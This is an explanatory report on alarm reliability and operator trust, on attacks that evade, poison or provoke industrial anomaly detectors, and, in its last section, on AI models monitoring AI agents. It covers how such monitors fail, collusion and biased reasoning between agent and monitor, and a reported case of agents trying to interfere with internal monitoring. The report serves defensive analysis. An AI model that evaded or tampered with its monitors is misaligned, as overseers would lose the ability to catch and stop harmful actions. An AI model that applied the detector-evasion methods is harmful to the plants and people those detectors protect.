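In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students followed a drifting target with a joystick and pressed a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. The gauge failed in half of the 80 scored trials.

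One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

As the theory predicts, false alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with the perfect one. Missed alarms did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid also responded in 0.4 seconds when it sounded.

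But false alarms reduced reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Their joystick errors during silence were instead about twice as large as those of the groups with a perfect aid or none, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. The miss-prone aid also made tracking worse, and the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

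An earlier experiment measured where people looked. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges that showed the health of the drone's systems. The table compares pilots with different health monitors. The first three columns cover failures that happened while the pilot was inspecting a target, and the last covers quiet periods.

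| Health monitor | Failures caught | Time to respond | Time to first look at the gauges | Share of time looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 13% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 6% |
| 60% right, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 11% |
| 60% right, mostly missed alarms | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s | 19% |

Busy pilots caught fewer failures with either imperfect monitor than with no monitor. Those whose monitor gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and about seven more to check whether the alarm was real. In quiet periods, every group caught every failure. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

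Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms make people distrust a monitor's silence because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, so it damages trust in the whole system. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each answer, a red or green light showed the computer's classification of the image. After each answer, the program showed whether the student had been right, which made false alarms and misses equally visible.

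The effect remained. In two groups of students, the green light was right 90% of the time. The group whose red light was right 95% of the time relied on the green light, but the group whose red light was right 75% of the time did not rely on it at all. Changing the accuracy of the green light made no difference to how students responded to the red one. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something so much that any loss of trust makes them check for themselves.

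### When people stop responding

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how compliance changes with an alarm's precision. The 256 participants inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. The alarm always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%.

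In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them. Those whose alarms were right at least 70% of the time responded to almost all of them. Among the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly every one.

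Ignoring the alarms was sensible here, because a wrong response lost two points whether it was a miss or a false alarm. At a precision of 30%, someone who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who responded to a random 30% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

The penalties are rarely equal in a real plant. When a missed failure would be disastrous, responding can be the better choice even if few alarms are real. Operators who have learned that the alarm is usually wrong may still ignore it. If a detector catches 80% of failures but the operator acts on only 16% of its alarms, h falls to about 13%.

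Where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots are already required to do this for collision-avoidance alarms. Designers can also decide in advance that an alarm should be ignored, as they apparently did with the low-fuel warning that G-VATL's computer disregarded.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. However, their method could not separate the effect of false alarms well from the effect of more trustworthy silences. Making faults rarer lowered the alarm's precision but also made its silences more trustworthy, so the people who had the most false alarms also had the best reason to trust silence.

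### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues analyzed 12 studies more formally for the FAA in *Separation Management* (2012) and estimated 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They could not find a similar cutoff for precision.

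Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it.

The 70% figure is of little use for rare faults because it counts every time the detector is correctly silent as a success. A plant detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is right about 99.9% of the time, even if fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would also pass. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It passed the 65% mark when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, but failed when they counted none of them.

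An aid can also make people miss things they would have found alone. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other readers' errors on other cases.

The software could have these effects even on readers who said they distrusted it, so blind trust doesn't fully explain them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that dismissing false marks takes time that readers need to search the rest of the image. Readers may also become less cautious about a borderline feature if the software hasn't marked it. Similarly, an operator who used to inspect the tank every morning might stop once a detector was monitoring it.

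### Where people tolerated false alarms

Field evidence from air traffic control is more encouraging. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data for 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

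Controllers can also watch the aircraft on radar, so the alert is not their only source of information. About half the alerts were real, a far higher share than a detector of rare faults is likely to achieve. The study covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

People who don't respond to an alert may still be paying attention to the monitor. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of these were very brief.

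False alarms can still burden people who continue to do their jobs well. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports a case in which experts judged 313 conflict alerts, nearly all of those reviewed, to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure whether controllers missed real conflicts.

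Some extra false alarms may be worth accepting. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a simulated flying task while watching for other aircraft with the help of a conflict alarm. Across 80 aircraft, one version of the alarm gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts, while a more sensitive version gave 16 false alarms and missed 4. Pilots complied less with the sensitive alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. However, the sensitive alarm's precision was 72%, only slightly below the other version's 78%.

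### How many alarms can an operator handle?

The main industry guidelines limiting how often alarms sound are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for large plants with central control rooms. In steady operation, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, which allows time to assess the problem, act and see the result. More than two alarms in ten minutes is considered poor, and more than ten is an alarm flood, meaning more than the operator can manage.

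Many plants have struggled to meet these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the target for normal operation, and that the target for major upsets was difficult to meet.

Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before the 1994 explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Staff kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. The EU's Joint Research Centre records that the alarms overwhelmed the operators, who didn't know the valve was stuck, and that the layout of their screens made the cause hard to understand.

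A learned detector might notice a broken operating assumption such as the stuck valve. But in a general upset, as in a grid emergency, a detector trained on normal operation would probably have been in alarm already, giving the operators one more alarm to deal with. One lesson in IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* is to limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

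In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, operators there routinely ignored alarms. Investigators counted 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives 8,500 as the count for a 12-hour shift. The table converts these figures to the units of the guidance, assuming one operator received every alarm. The last column is for the earlier detector that decides every 30 seconds with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

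| Alarms per ten minutes | Guidance | Australian gas plant | One learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | About 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.02 |
| Major upset | At most 10 | About 118 | – |

The detector easily meets the target for normal operation, and it would take about 50 like it to use up an operator's whole allowance. Its alarms would still be hard to believe. If the plant has one real fault a year, an operator who works a quarter of the shifts would get about 260 false alarms a year and a real one every four or five years. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real, whereas even the least precise alarm that Manzey and colleagues tested was right one time in ten.

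A poor detector may also make operators trust the other alarms in the control room less. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants monitor two gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants seemed to form a single level of trust in both. If operators do the same, adding a learned detector could reduce their compliance with conventional alarms that work well, an effect the break-even rule leaves out.

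### Showing how likely an alarm is to be real

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a real problem is, for example amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that such alarms improve decisions when people have no other information.

Other results are less promising. Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-level alarm with one that added a middle level for uncertain cases, and found that the extra level gave no overall benefit. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, it made responses faster when the flying task was easy but slower when it was hard. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which a fairly accurate aid gave its judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People still made poor use of the aid, combining its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs when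 working together.

A likelihood display could help with rare faults, because some of a detector's alarms can be far more likely to be real than others. In the earlier biased level sensor example, a sample just past the lowest-cost alarm limit, 3.15 standard deviations from the normal line, has about a 0.1% chance of being faulty. At 4.88 standard deviations the chance is 50%, and at 6 it is 99%. An operator could leave the weakest alarms for the next routine inspection and act on the strongest at once.

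But a detector trained only on normal data can't supply these percentages. A conformal p-value is no substitute, because the chance of a real fault could be tiny even when the p-value is very low.

### Letting operators check

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 participants could check whether an alarm was real before responding, using a check that took about eight seconds and was always right. Alarm fatigue almost disappeared. When 10% of alarms were real, people checked nearly every alarm and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 90% were real, they made the right decision only 87% of the time, partly because they often responded without checking.

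The checks took time from other work. When alarms were right half the time or less, participants who could check completed about a fifth fewer orders in their other task than participants in the first experiment, who couldn't check.

Making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. A heavier workload had a larger effect. When the researchers added a third task, people whose alarms were right 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on checking, since operators are busiest during an upset.

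### Why a learned detector's alarm is harder to check

A conventional limit alarm identifies one measurement and one limit. If a tank's high-level alarm sounds, the operator can check a second gauge and, if the level really is high, stop the pump. HSE's guidance requires every alarm to have a defined response, but an alarm that means only "this is unusual" doesn't have one.

When the level sensor was biased, for example, an operator who looked at only the level or only the voltage would have seen a normal value and suspected a false alarm.

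Explaining the alarm might help, but none of these experiments tested that. A simple explanation divides the detector's score among the variables that produced it. For the biased sensor, the PCA score of 0.32 splits into 0.16 for the level and 0.16 for the voltage. From this, the operator can see that the relation between the two needs investigating, but not which one is wrong. A leak, which produces the same readings, would get the same explanation. In a plant with dozens of variables, the operator may have many more places to look.

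The operator therefore has to inspect the equipment, perhaps by measuring the water with a dipstick. That takes longer than eight seconds, and checking a helicopter gearbox takes much longer. The inspection may also be inconclusive, as with the unexplained input-shaft alert on one of Bristow's helicopters. Operators who never learn whether such alarms were real can't accurately judge the detector's precision.

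Monitors derived from a proof have an advantage here. When Mitsch and Platzer's monitor rejects a step, engineers can see which condition failed, such as the water rising faster than the pump could fill the tank. They then know which measurements to check.

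## Can an attacker evade the detector or set it off at will?

An attacker who understands the detector may be able to damage the plant without triggering an alarm, or trigger so many alarms that operators can't tell which are real. The catch rates in earlier sections are a poor guide to either risk because they come mostly from faults and disturbances that weren't designed to defeat a particular detector. Blakely's disturbances, for example, followed fixed procedures.

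### Random faults and chosen ones

Suppose a detector catches eight of ten equally common faults, so its miss rate is 20%. An attacker who knows which two it misses will use only those, and the miss rate becomes 100%. The rate rises because the faults no longer come from the mixture engineers used to test the detector.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this on a room-sized water treatment plant. The plant doses water with acid to keep its pH near 7, and water below pH 5 damages the filters and pipes. Their detector compared the measured pH with a model's prediction and added up the differences over time. It caught every attack they first tried, including one that kept a pump running while reporting it as off.

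They then designed attacks that kept the detector's score just below its alarm limit. Against a linear model like the one in the first test, such an attack could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The detection rate for these attacks is 0% by definition, because the attacker adjusts to whatever limit the engineers choose.

Test datasets can cover a narrow range of even ordinary attacks. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) compared three public datasets that researchers commonly use to test industrial detectors. Repeating patterns dominate the attacks in one, drift and oscillation are prominent in another, and the third has many frozen readings. A detector's miss rate on repeating patterns is weak evidence of how often it would miss slow drift, and weaker still if an attacker has shaped the drift to look normal.

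### Falsified sensor readings

Most of the research concerns attackers who can alter readings on their way to the detector. The threat is realistic because many industrial devices are decades old and can't authenticate or encrypt their messages.

The tank example shows why altering a few readings can be enough to evade the detector. If an attacker opens a leak, the pump needs 6.4 V instead of 6 V to hold the water at 30 cm, and the PCA detector raises an alarm because that voltage doesn't fit that level. If the attacker also reports a level of 34 cm to the detector and leaves the voltage unchanged, the two values fit again and the SPE falls from 0.32 to zero.

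Two older studies found the same weakness in neural detectors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested an autoencoder on data from a water distribution testbed with 82 variables. The autoencoder flagged 68% of the samples recorded during attacks when the attacker made no attempt at concealment. It flagged 12% when the attacker knew how the detector worked and altered four of the 82 readings to hide the attack.

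An attacker didn't need to know the detector, although knowing it helped. An attacker who had only recordings of normal operation could train a separate network to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. When the attacker controlled every reading, this lowered the share of flagged samples to 31%. The method also worked against two other kinds of neural detector. In a live trial on the testbed, where the attacker again controlled every reading, the autoencoder caught four of five manipulations when they weren't concealed, but none when they were.

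In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) tested a recurrent network that forecasts the next readings. They used SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset from a scaled-down treatment plant where researchers had staged attacks such as overflowing a tank. The table gives their results for a detector that monitored only continuous measurements, such as levels and flows, and one that also monitored the states of pumps and valves.

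| | Continuous measurements only | Pumps and valves included |
|---|---|---|
| Variables monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that concealment hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of variables altered | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also evaded a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

These figures are for a very capable attacker who knows the detector completely and can predict everything the plant will do except the random noise in its sensors, which caused all three failures. The last row is closer to a real attack because the attacker knew the retrained detector's training data and design but not its exact parameters.

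The attacker could also send false data to the detector but not to the controller. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers found no effective way to make the same false readings both carry out the physical attack and fool the detector. Giving the detector the same data as the controller may therefore make evasion harder, but one broken sensor can then mislead both.

### Message timing

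Other detectors monitor network traffic instead of the plant's readings. They might catch an attacker who replays old readings, a tactic that fooled every detector Blakely tested. But Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) found in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that an attacker can sometimes evade these detectors by changing only the arrival times of messages.

The detectors in the study summarised traffic in two-second blocks, using features such as the number of messages and the gaps between them. A small shift in timing can move a message into the neighbouring block and change the summaries of both blocks. The attacker does not change the content of the messages and needs no access to the detector, even to test whether an attempt works.

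The attack's success varied greatly with the type of traffic. With shifts of up to one second, it hid 85% to 96% of the blocks that three detectors had flagged in one dataset's distributed denial-of-service traffic. In the other dataset, it hid almost none of the traffic with the same label. The high figures include blocks that the attack emptied of messages, leaving the detector nothing to classify.

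Larger timing shifts hid more traffic from the detectors but were easier to notice. In the category that Ennaji and colleagues examined most fully, a check for clock drift missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34% when they could reach a full second. All three detectors were trained on labelled attacks, so the results may not carry over to detectors trained only on normal traffic.

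### Contaminated training data

An attacker with access to the plant's stored records could corrupt the detector before it is in use. Engineers can also do this by accident if they label data recorded during an attack as normal. A detector trained on such data may treat the attack as normal, just as one trained on readings from a biased level sensor would accept the bias.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors, again using SWaT. They added attack samples to the normal training data, increasing its size by 1% to 10%. The table shows eight of the detectors and the lowest average F1 each reached under any type of contamination.

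| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Attacks made up 12% of the data, so a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of about 0.22. Three of the best detectors on clean data therefore became practically useless. Much of the damage came from the first attack samples added. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack samples cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.85 to about 0.34.

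That detector scores a sample by its distance from the closest training samples, so a few planted examples can make an attack look normal. PCA is less sensitive to a few samples because it summarises all the data at once. In the tank example, the SPE limit was 0.22 and the biased sensor scored 0.32. If 1% of the training samples came from a period with that bias, and engineers calculated the limit from the same data, the limit would rise only to about 0.25. With 10%, it would rise to about 0.5, and PCA would miss the bias too.

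PCA did better than this at 10% in the study, probably in part because Ozbek and colleagues set every alarm limit using clean, labelled data, which a plant with corrupted records might not have. They also didn't optimise the contamination against particular detectors, and they cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA. However, the planted samples often came from the same attacks as the test samples, sometimes only moments apart. This probably exaggerates the harm to detectors that rely on close neighbours, since a real attacker would have to plant examples resembling an attack that hadn't happened yet.

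### When no monitor can tell

Better algorithms can't solve every case. Suppose the tank has two level sensors and an attacker may control either one. One reads 30 cm and the other reads 52 cm, which is over the limit. Without other evidence, the monitor can't tell which reading is right. If it stops the pump, it may interrupt a healthy tank, but if it leaves the pump running, it may keep filling a tank that is already over the limit.

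A third sensor settles the matter if the attacker controls at most one, because two honest sensors will agree. Al-Eryani proved a general version of this in 2026 for run-time assurance, the arrangement in which a monitor hands control to a verified fallback. Let q be the number of measurement channels that the attacker may control. With noiseless sensors, a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a system that is still well within its limits only if

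the readings still determine the system's state after the removal of any 2q channels.

If q is 1, three level sensors are enough because removing any two still leaves one, while removing two from a pair leaves none. The requirement is to withstand losing 2q channels rather than q because the monitor has to compare two explanations of the same readings, in each of which a different set of q channels is corrupted. If only those 2q channels distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, both explanations fit equally well. However, the monitor may need only enough of the state to tell whether the system is safe.

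This limit applies to verified monitors as well as learned ones. The proof for a verified decision module assumes accurate measurements. The module would still evaluate its switching condition correctly for the readings it received, but those readings no longer determine whether the real tank meets the condition. More training can't help a learned detector, because the safe and unsafe cases produce identical data.

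Al-Eryani illustrated the choice with a simulated mobile network of six cells, in which the load had to stay below 1. The attacker controlled two measurement channels and influenced the controller.

| How the monitor handled the readings | Highest true load | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the explanation the attacker preferred | 52.9 | Never |
| Used the single state that fitted best | 0.77 | Step 14 |
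| Switched as soon as explanations conflicted | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switched when any possible state was near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |

Only the monitor that accepted the attacker's explanation let the load exceed its limit. The best-fit method, which is common practice, detected the danger in time. But all three monitors that kept the load within its limit would also have switched if a safe system had produced the same readings.

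The attack in the table assumes an exact model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with errors of 1%, the false readings left detectable traces in 92% of trials. Real attackers may therefore find it much harder to evade detection than the theorem suggests, but engineers can't base a guarantee on attackers lacking an exact model.

An attacker who can alter both commands and readings can carry out a covert attack, which changes the commands and removes the effect of the change from the readings. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) cites a proof that nothing done only on the controller's side can detect this. The attack resembles the coordinated false readings that pass a power grid's bad-data test.

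### Provoking false alarms

Setting off a detector should usually be easier than evading it. To evade it, an attacker has to keep every monitored relation looking normal, but breaking just one is enough to cause an alarm. In the tank example, sending the detector a level reading 4 cm below the true level would trigger it. If the alarm switches off the pump, the tank soon drains below its permitted minimum.

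An attacker may be able to set off the detector without falsifying any data. For example, anyone able to warm the cooling water in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant could probably trigger a detector trained only on cooler water. Authentication wouldn't prevent this, since it confirms where a message came from and not whether the situation is dangerous.

The best direct evidence comes from Al-Eryani's simulated network. One monitor there switched away from the main controller whenever any possible state was near the limit. This stopped the attacker from causing an undetected overload, but the attacker could still force a switch at will by pushing the load far enough in a direction the trusted measurements couldn't reveal. Such a switch is safe in Simplex, but it may not be in an inverted arrangement that shuts equipment down.

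*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) considers a defence that restarts the controller after an alarm. The paper treats a false alarm as an additional attack, because both interrupt control in the same way. This equivalence is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of what happens when someone provokes alarms on purpose.

Evidence about exhausting operators is more indirect. An attacker could try to cause the alarm fatigue that Manzey and colleagues saw in their experiments, wait for the operators to stop responding or raise the alarm limit, and then begin the real attack. Those experiments had no attacker, though, and the evasion attacks studied by Erba, Zizzo, Ennaji and their colleagues were meant to suppress alarms, not provoke them. How well this would work against a learned detector in a control room is therefore largely a matter of inference.

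A verified gate on the detector's commands, like the one described earlier for the tank, limits the harm, but the attacker could still disrupt production and waste the operators' time.

### Measurements that are harder to falsify

Physical relations between readings make evasion harder, because false readings must fit the real ones. When Erba and colleagues replayed old readings for every sensor in a simulated water network, the detector flagged none of the attack samples. When they replayed only some of the sensors, it usually flagged more samples than it had without any concealment, because the old and current readings didn't fit together. Replay reduced detection only once it covered about 40 of the 43 variables. An attacker who instead adjusted the false readings to fit the others needed to falsify far fewer variables.

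*INVARLLM* (2024) proposes using a language model to help find physical relations that a plant's readings should always satisfy. It assumes that attackers can't compromise every device. This is reasonable for a plant with many kinds of equipment, but a single network connection may carry readings from several devices, so an attacker may face fewer barriers than there are sensors.

Independent measurements give stronger protection. Al-Eryani simulated a network with six channels that handsets could influence and counters inside the base stations that handsets couldn't. With two such counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. With three, it could tolerate corruption of all six, because the counters alone determined the state. Similarly, a float switch wired directly to the tank's pump would work no matter how many networked sensors an attacker controlled. The placement of trusted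 sensors also matters, and Al-Eryani warns against choosing it by intuition.

Cryptography can protect readings on their way from the sensor to the detector. *zkSTAR* (2025) aims to ensure that any attack large enough to cause damage either triggers an alarm or breaks the system's cryptographic guarantees. It leaves to future work a formal limit on the chance that an attacker suppresses an alarm. An attacker who tampers with the sensor, or heats the pipe beside it, can still produce false readings that pass every cryptographic check.

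### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

If some attacks will always escape detection, engineers can ask how much harm those attacks could do. Urbina and colleagues propose plotting, for each alarm limit, the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows a smaller deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

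Their comparison of two kinds of alarm test shows why this is useful. A stateless test looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm if the residual r, the difference between prediction and measurement, is too large. A stateful test keeps a running total S, which it updates at each reading:

S becomes max(0, S + |r| − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit. The constant δ is slightly larger than the typical size of r, so S stays near zero in normal operation, but small errors that persist make S grow.

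Suppose the pump raises the tank's level by 0.5 cm a second, and an attacker makes the sensor report a slower rise. A stateless test with a limit of 0.2 cm lets the attacker hide 0.2 cm every second. If the water starts at 30 cm, the reading takes about 63 seconds to reach 49 cm, where the controller stops the pump. By then the water is at about 62 cm. A stateful test with δ at 0.06 cm lets the attacker hide only 0.06 cm a second, apart from a small amount at the start, and the water is at about 52 cm when the pump stops. The water still passes the 50 cm limit, but by about 2 cm instead of 12 cm.

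Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference on a real tank, where an attacker had to hide a deviation of 0.3 metres to cause an overflow. The stateless test prevented this only with limits so low that they caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented any spill at a setting that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes, or more than eight a day. That estimate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

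A better model of the plant also slowed the attacker. With the most detailed model of the acid-dosing system, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three with the linear model. No model prevented this indefinitely. The extra time helps only if something else, such as an independent pH sensor or a laboratory sample, could reveal the attack in those minutes.

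This way of judging detectors depends on finding the most harmful undetected attack. Engineers can calculate that attack for a simple test on a tank, but they may have to search for it when the detector is a neural network. A search that finds only harmless attacks may have missed a harmful one, so the measured damage is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could do.

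## What does this mean for AI models that monitor other AI models?

AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is typical to have one advanced AI model review another's actions and stop it before it does harm. The evidence from plants, aircraft and power grids only partly applies to this practice, because most of the machinery in those cases works correctly nearly all the time, and developers can't yet guarantee the same of an AI agent.

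### Which arrangement is inverted?

A verified checker can supervise an AI model. In the earlier example, a verified decision module supervised the neural network that ran the tank's pump. This is the usual arrangement, called Simplex.

An AI model can also supervise another AI model. For example, while a coding agent changes a company's billing software, a second model might read each command before it runs. Neither model is verified, so this isn't an inverted arrangement either.

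The arrangement is inverted only when an AI model supervises conventional or verified software. For example, a language model might read the logs of the tank's verified controller and be able to switch off the pump. The earlier findings on rare faults, spurious trips and ignored alarms apply directly to this case. A language model might do better than PCA in some ways, because it could read in the maintenance log that someone is cleaning the tank. But it could also do more harm, because PCA only produces a score, while an AI agent with access to the plant's software could change a target level or restart a controller. A verified gate on the monitor's commands is therefore even more important than for a simple detector.

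Simplex is not evidence that AI models can safely supervise each other, because its proof relies on a verified decision module and a safe fallback controller. Similarly, the losses from false alarms on a very reliable plant don't show that monitoring AI agents does more harm than good.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. An AI monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it flags nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged actions is harmful.

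If each flag takes a person three minutes to review, a day's flags take about 50 hours, or a full day's work for six or seven people. The table shows how this workload changes with the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Real flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 50 hours |
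| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 5 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1 hour |

A second AI model could sort the flags before people look at them. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false flags and passes on 95% of the real ones. Reviewers would then receive about 59 flags a day, one in seven of them real, and could check them all in three hours. But the two monitors together would catch about 86% of the harmful actions instead of 90%.

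*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers OpenAI uses to monitor its own internal agents. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values while it works. The runway study tested a similar monitor. The higher layers are, in order, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

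If each layer passes on only the actions it flags, a later layer can't catch a harmful action that an earlier one missed. The layers may also wrongly flag the same harmless actions. In that case, the second model in the example would clear fewer than 95% of the false flags, and people would have more to review.

### When many false alarms are worth it

The monitor in the example raises about 111 false flags for each harmful action it catches. By the break-even rule, the reviews are worthwhile if catching one harmful action saves more than the cost of 111 reviews, which take a reviewer less than six hours in total. Deleting a customer's records would easily cost more than that.

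Monitoring is even more useful when the agent is less reliable. If 1,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would catch 900 of them and raise about 1,000 false flags, so nearly half its flags would be correct.

The balance changes if every flag stops the agent. If a needless stop wastes an hour of work, the monitor wastes about 111 hours for each harmful action it catches. Software work can often wait, so many needless stops will do little other damage, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that agents may work in critical national infrastructure and financial services. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a bank's records to a new system may leave the bank worse off than letting it finish.

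### Shared mistakes

There are good reasons to expect dependent failures when one AI model monitors another. Two language models have probably learned from much of the same public text and may even come from the same developer.

Suppose the agent and its monitor have both learned from outdated documentation that a command lists old files, when the current version deletes them. The agent runs the command, and the monitor does not flag it. If half of all harmful actions come from shared misconceptions like this, and the monitor catches 10% of those and 90% of the rest, its overall catch rate is 50%. A test of only deliberate sabotage could still show a catch rate of 90%. A monitor from another developer should share fewer of the agent's misconceptions, though how many fewer is unclear.

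The agent can also influence its monitor, because it writes much of the text that the monitor reads. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that a monitor must be capable enough, must not collude with the model it watches, and must withstand biased reasoning. Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. An agent that wrongly concludes that a command is safe will often write down its reasons, and those reasons may convince the monitor.

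If an agent tries to avoid detection, its harmful actions are no longer a random sample, and the catch rate can fall as it does with a human attacker. Some evidence suggests this is a practical concern. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tried to interfere with internal monitoring. Their written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR, an independent evaluation group, found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

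One response is to monitor an AI model with a weaker one that developers have more reason to trust. Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied this pairing in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A weak monitor was better at watching a strong agent when the monitor had more computing time, and the extra time helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

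Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work, and a monitor can read it. Two commands from an agent may look identical, as a leak and a biased sensor did to the tank's detector, and the agent's reasoning may be the only sign that one of the commands has a harmful purpose.

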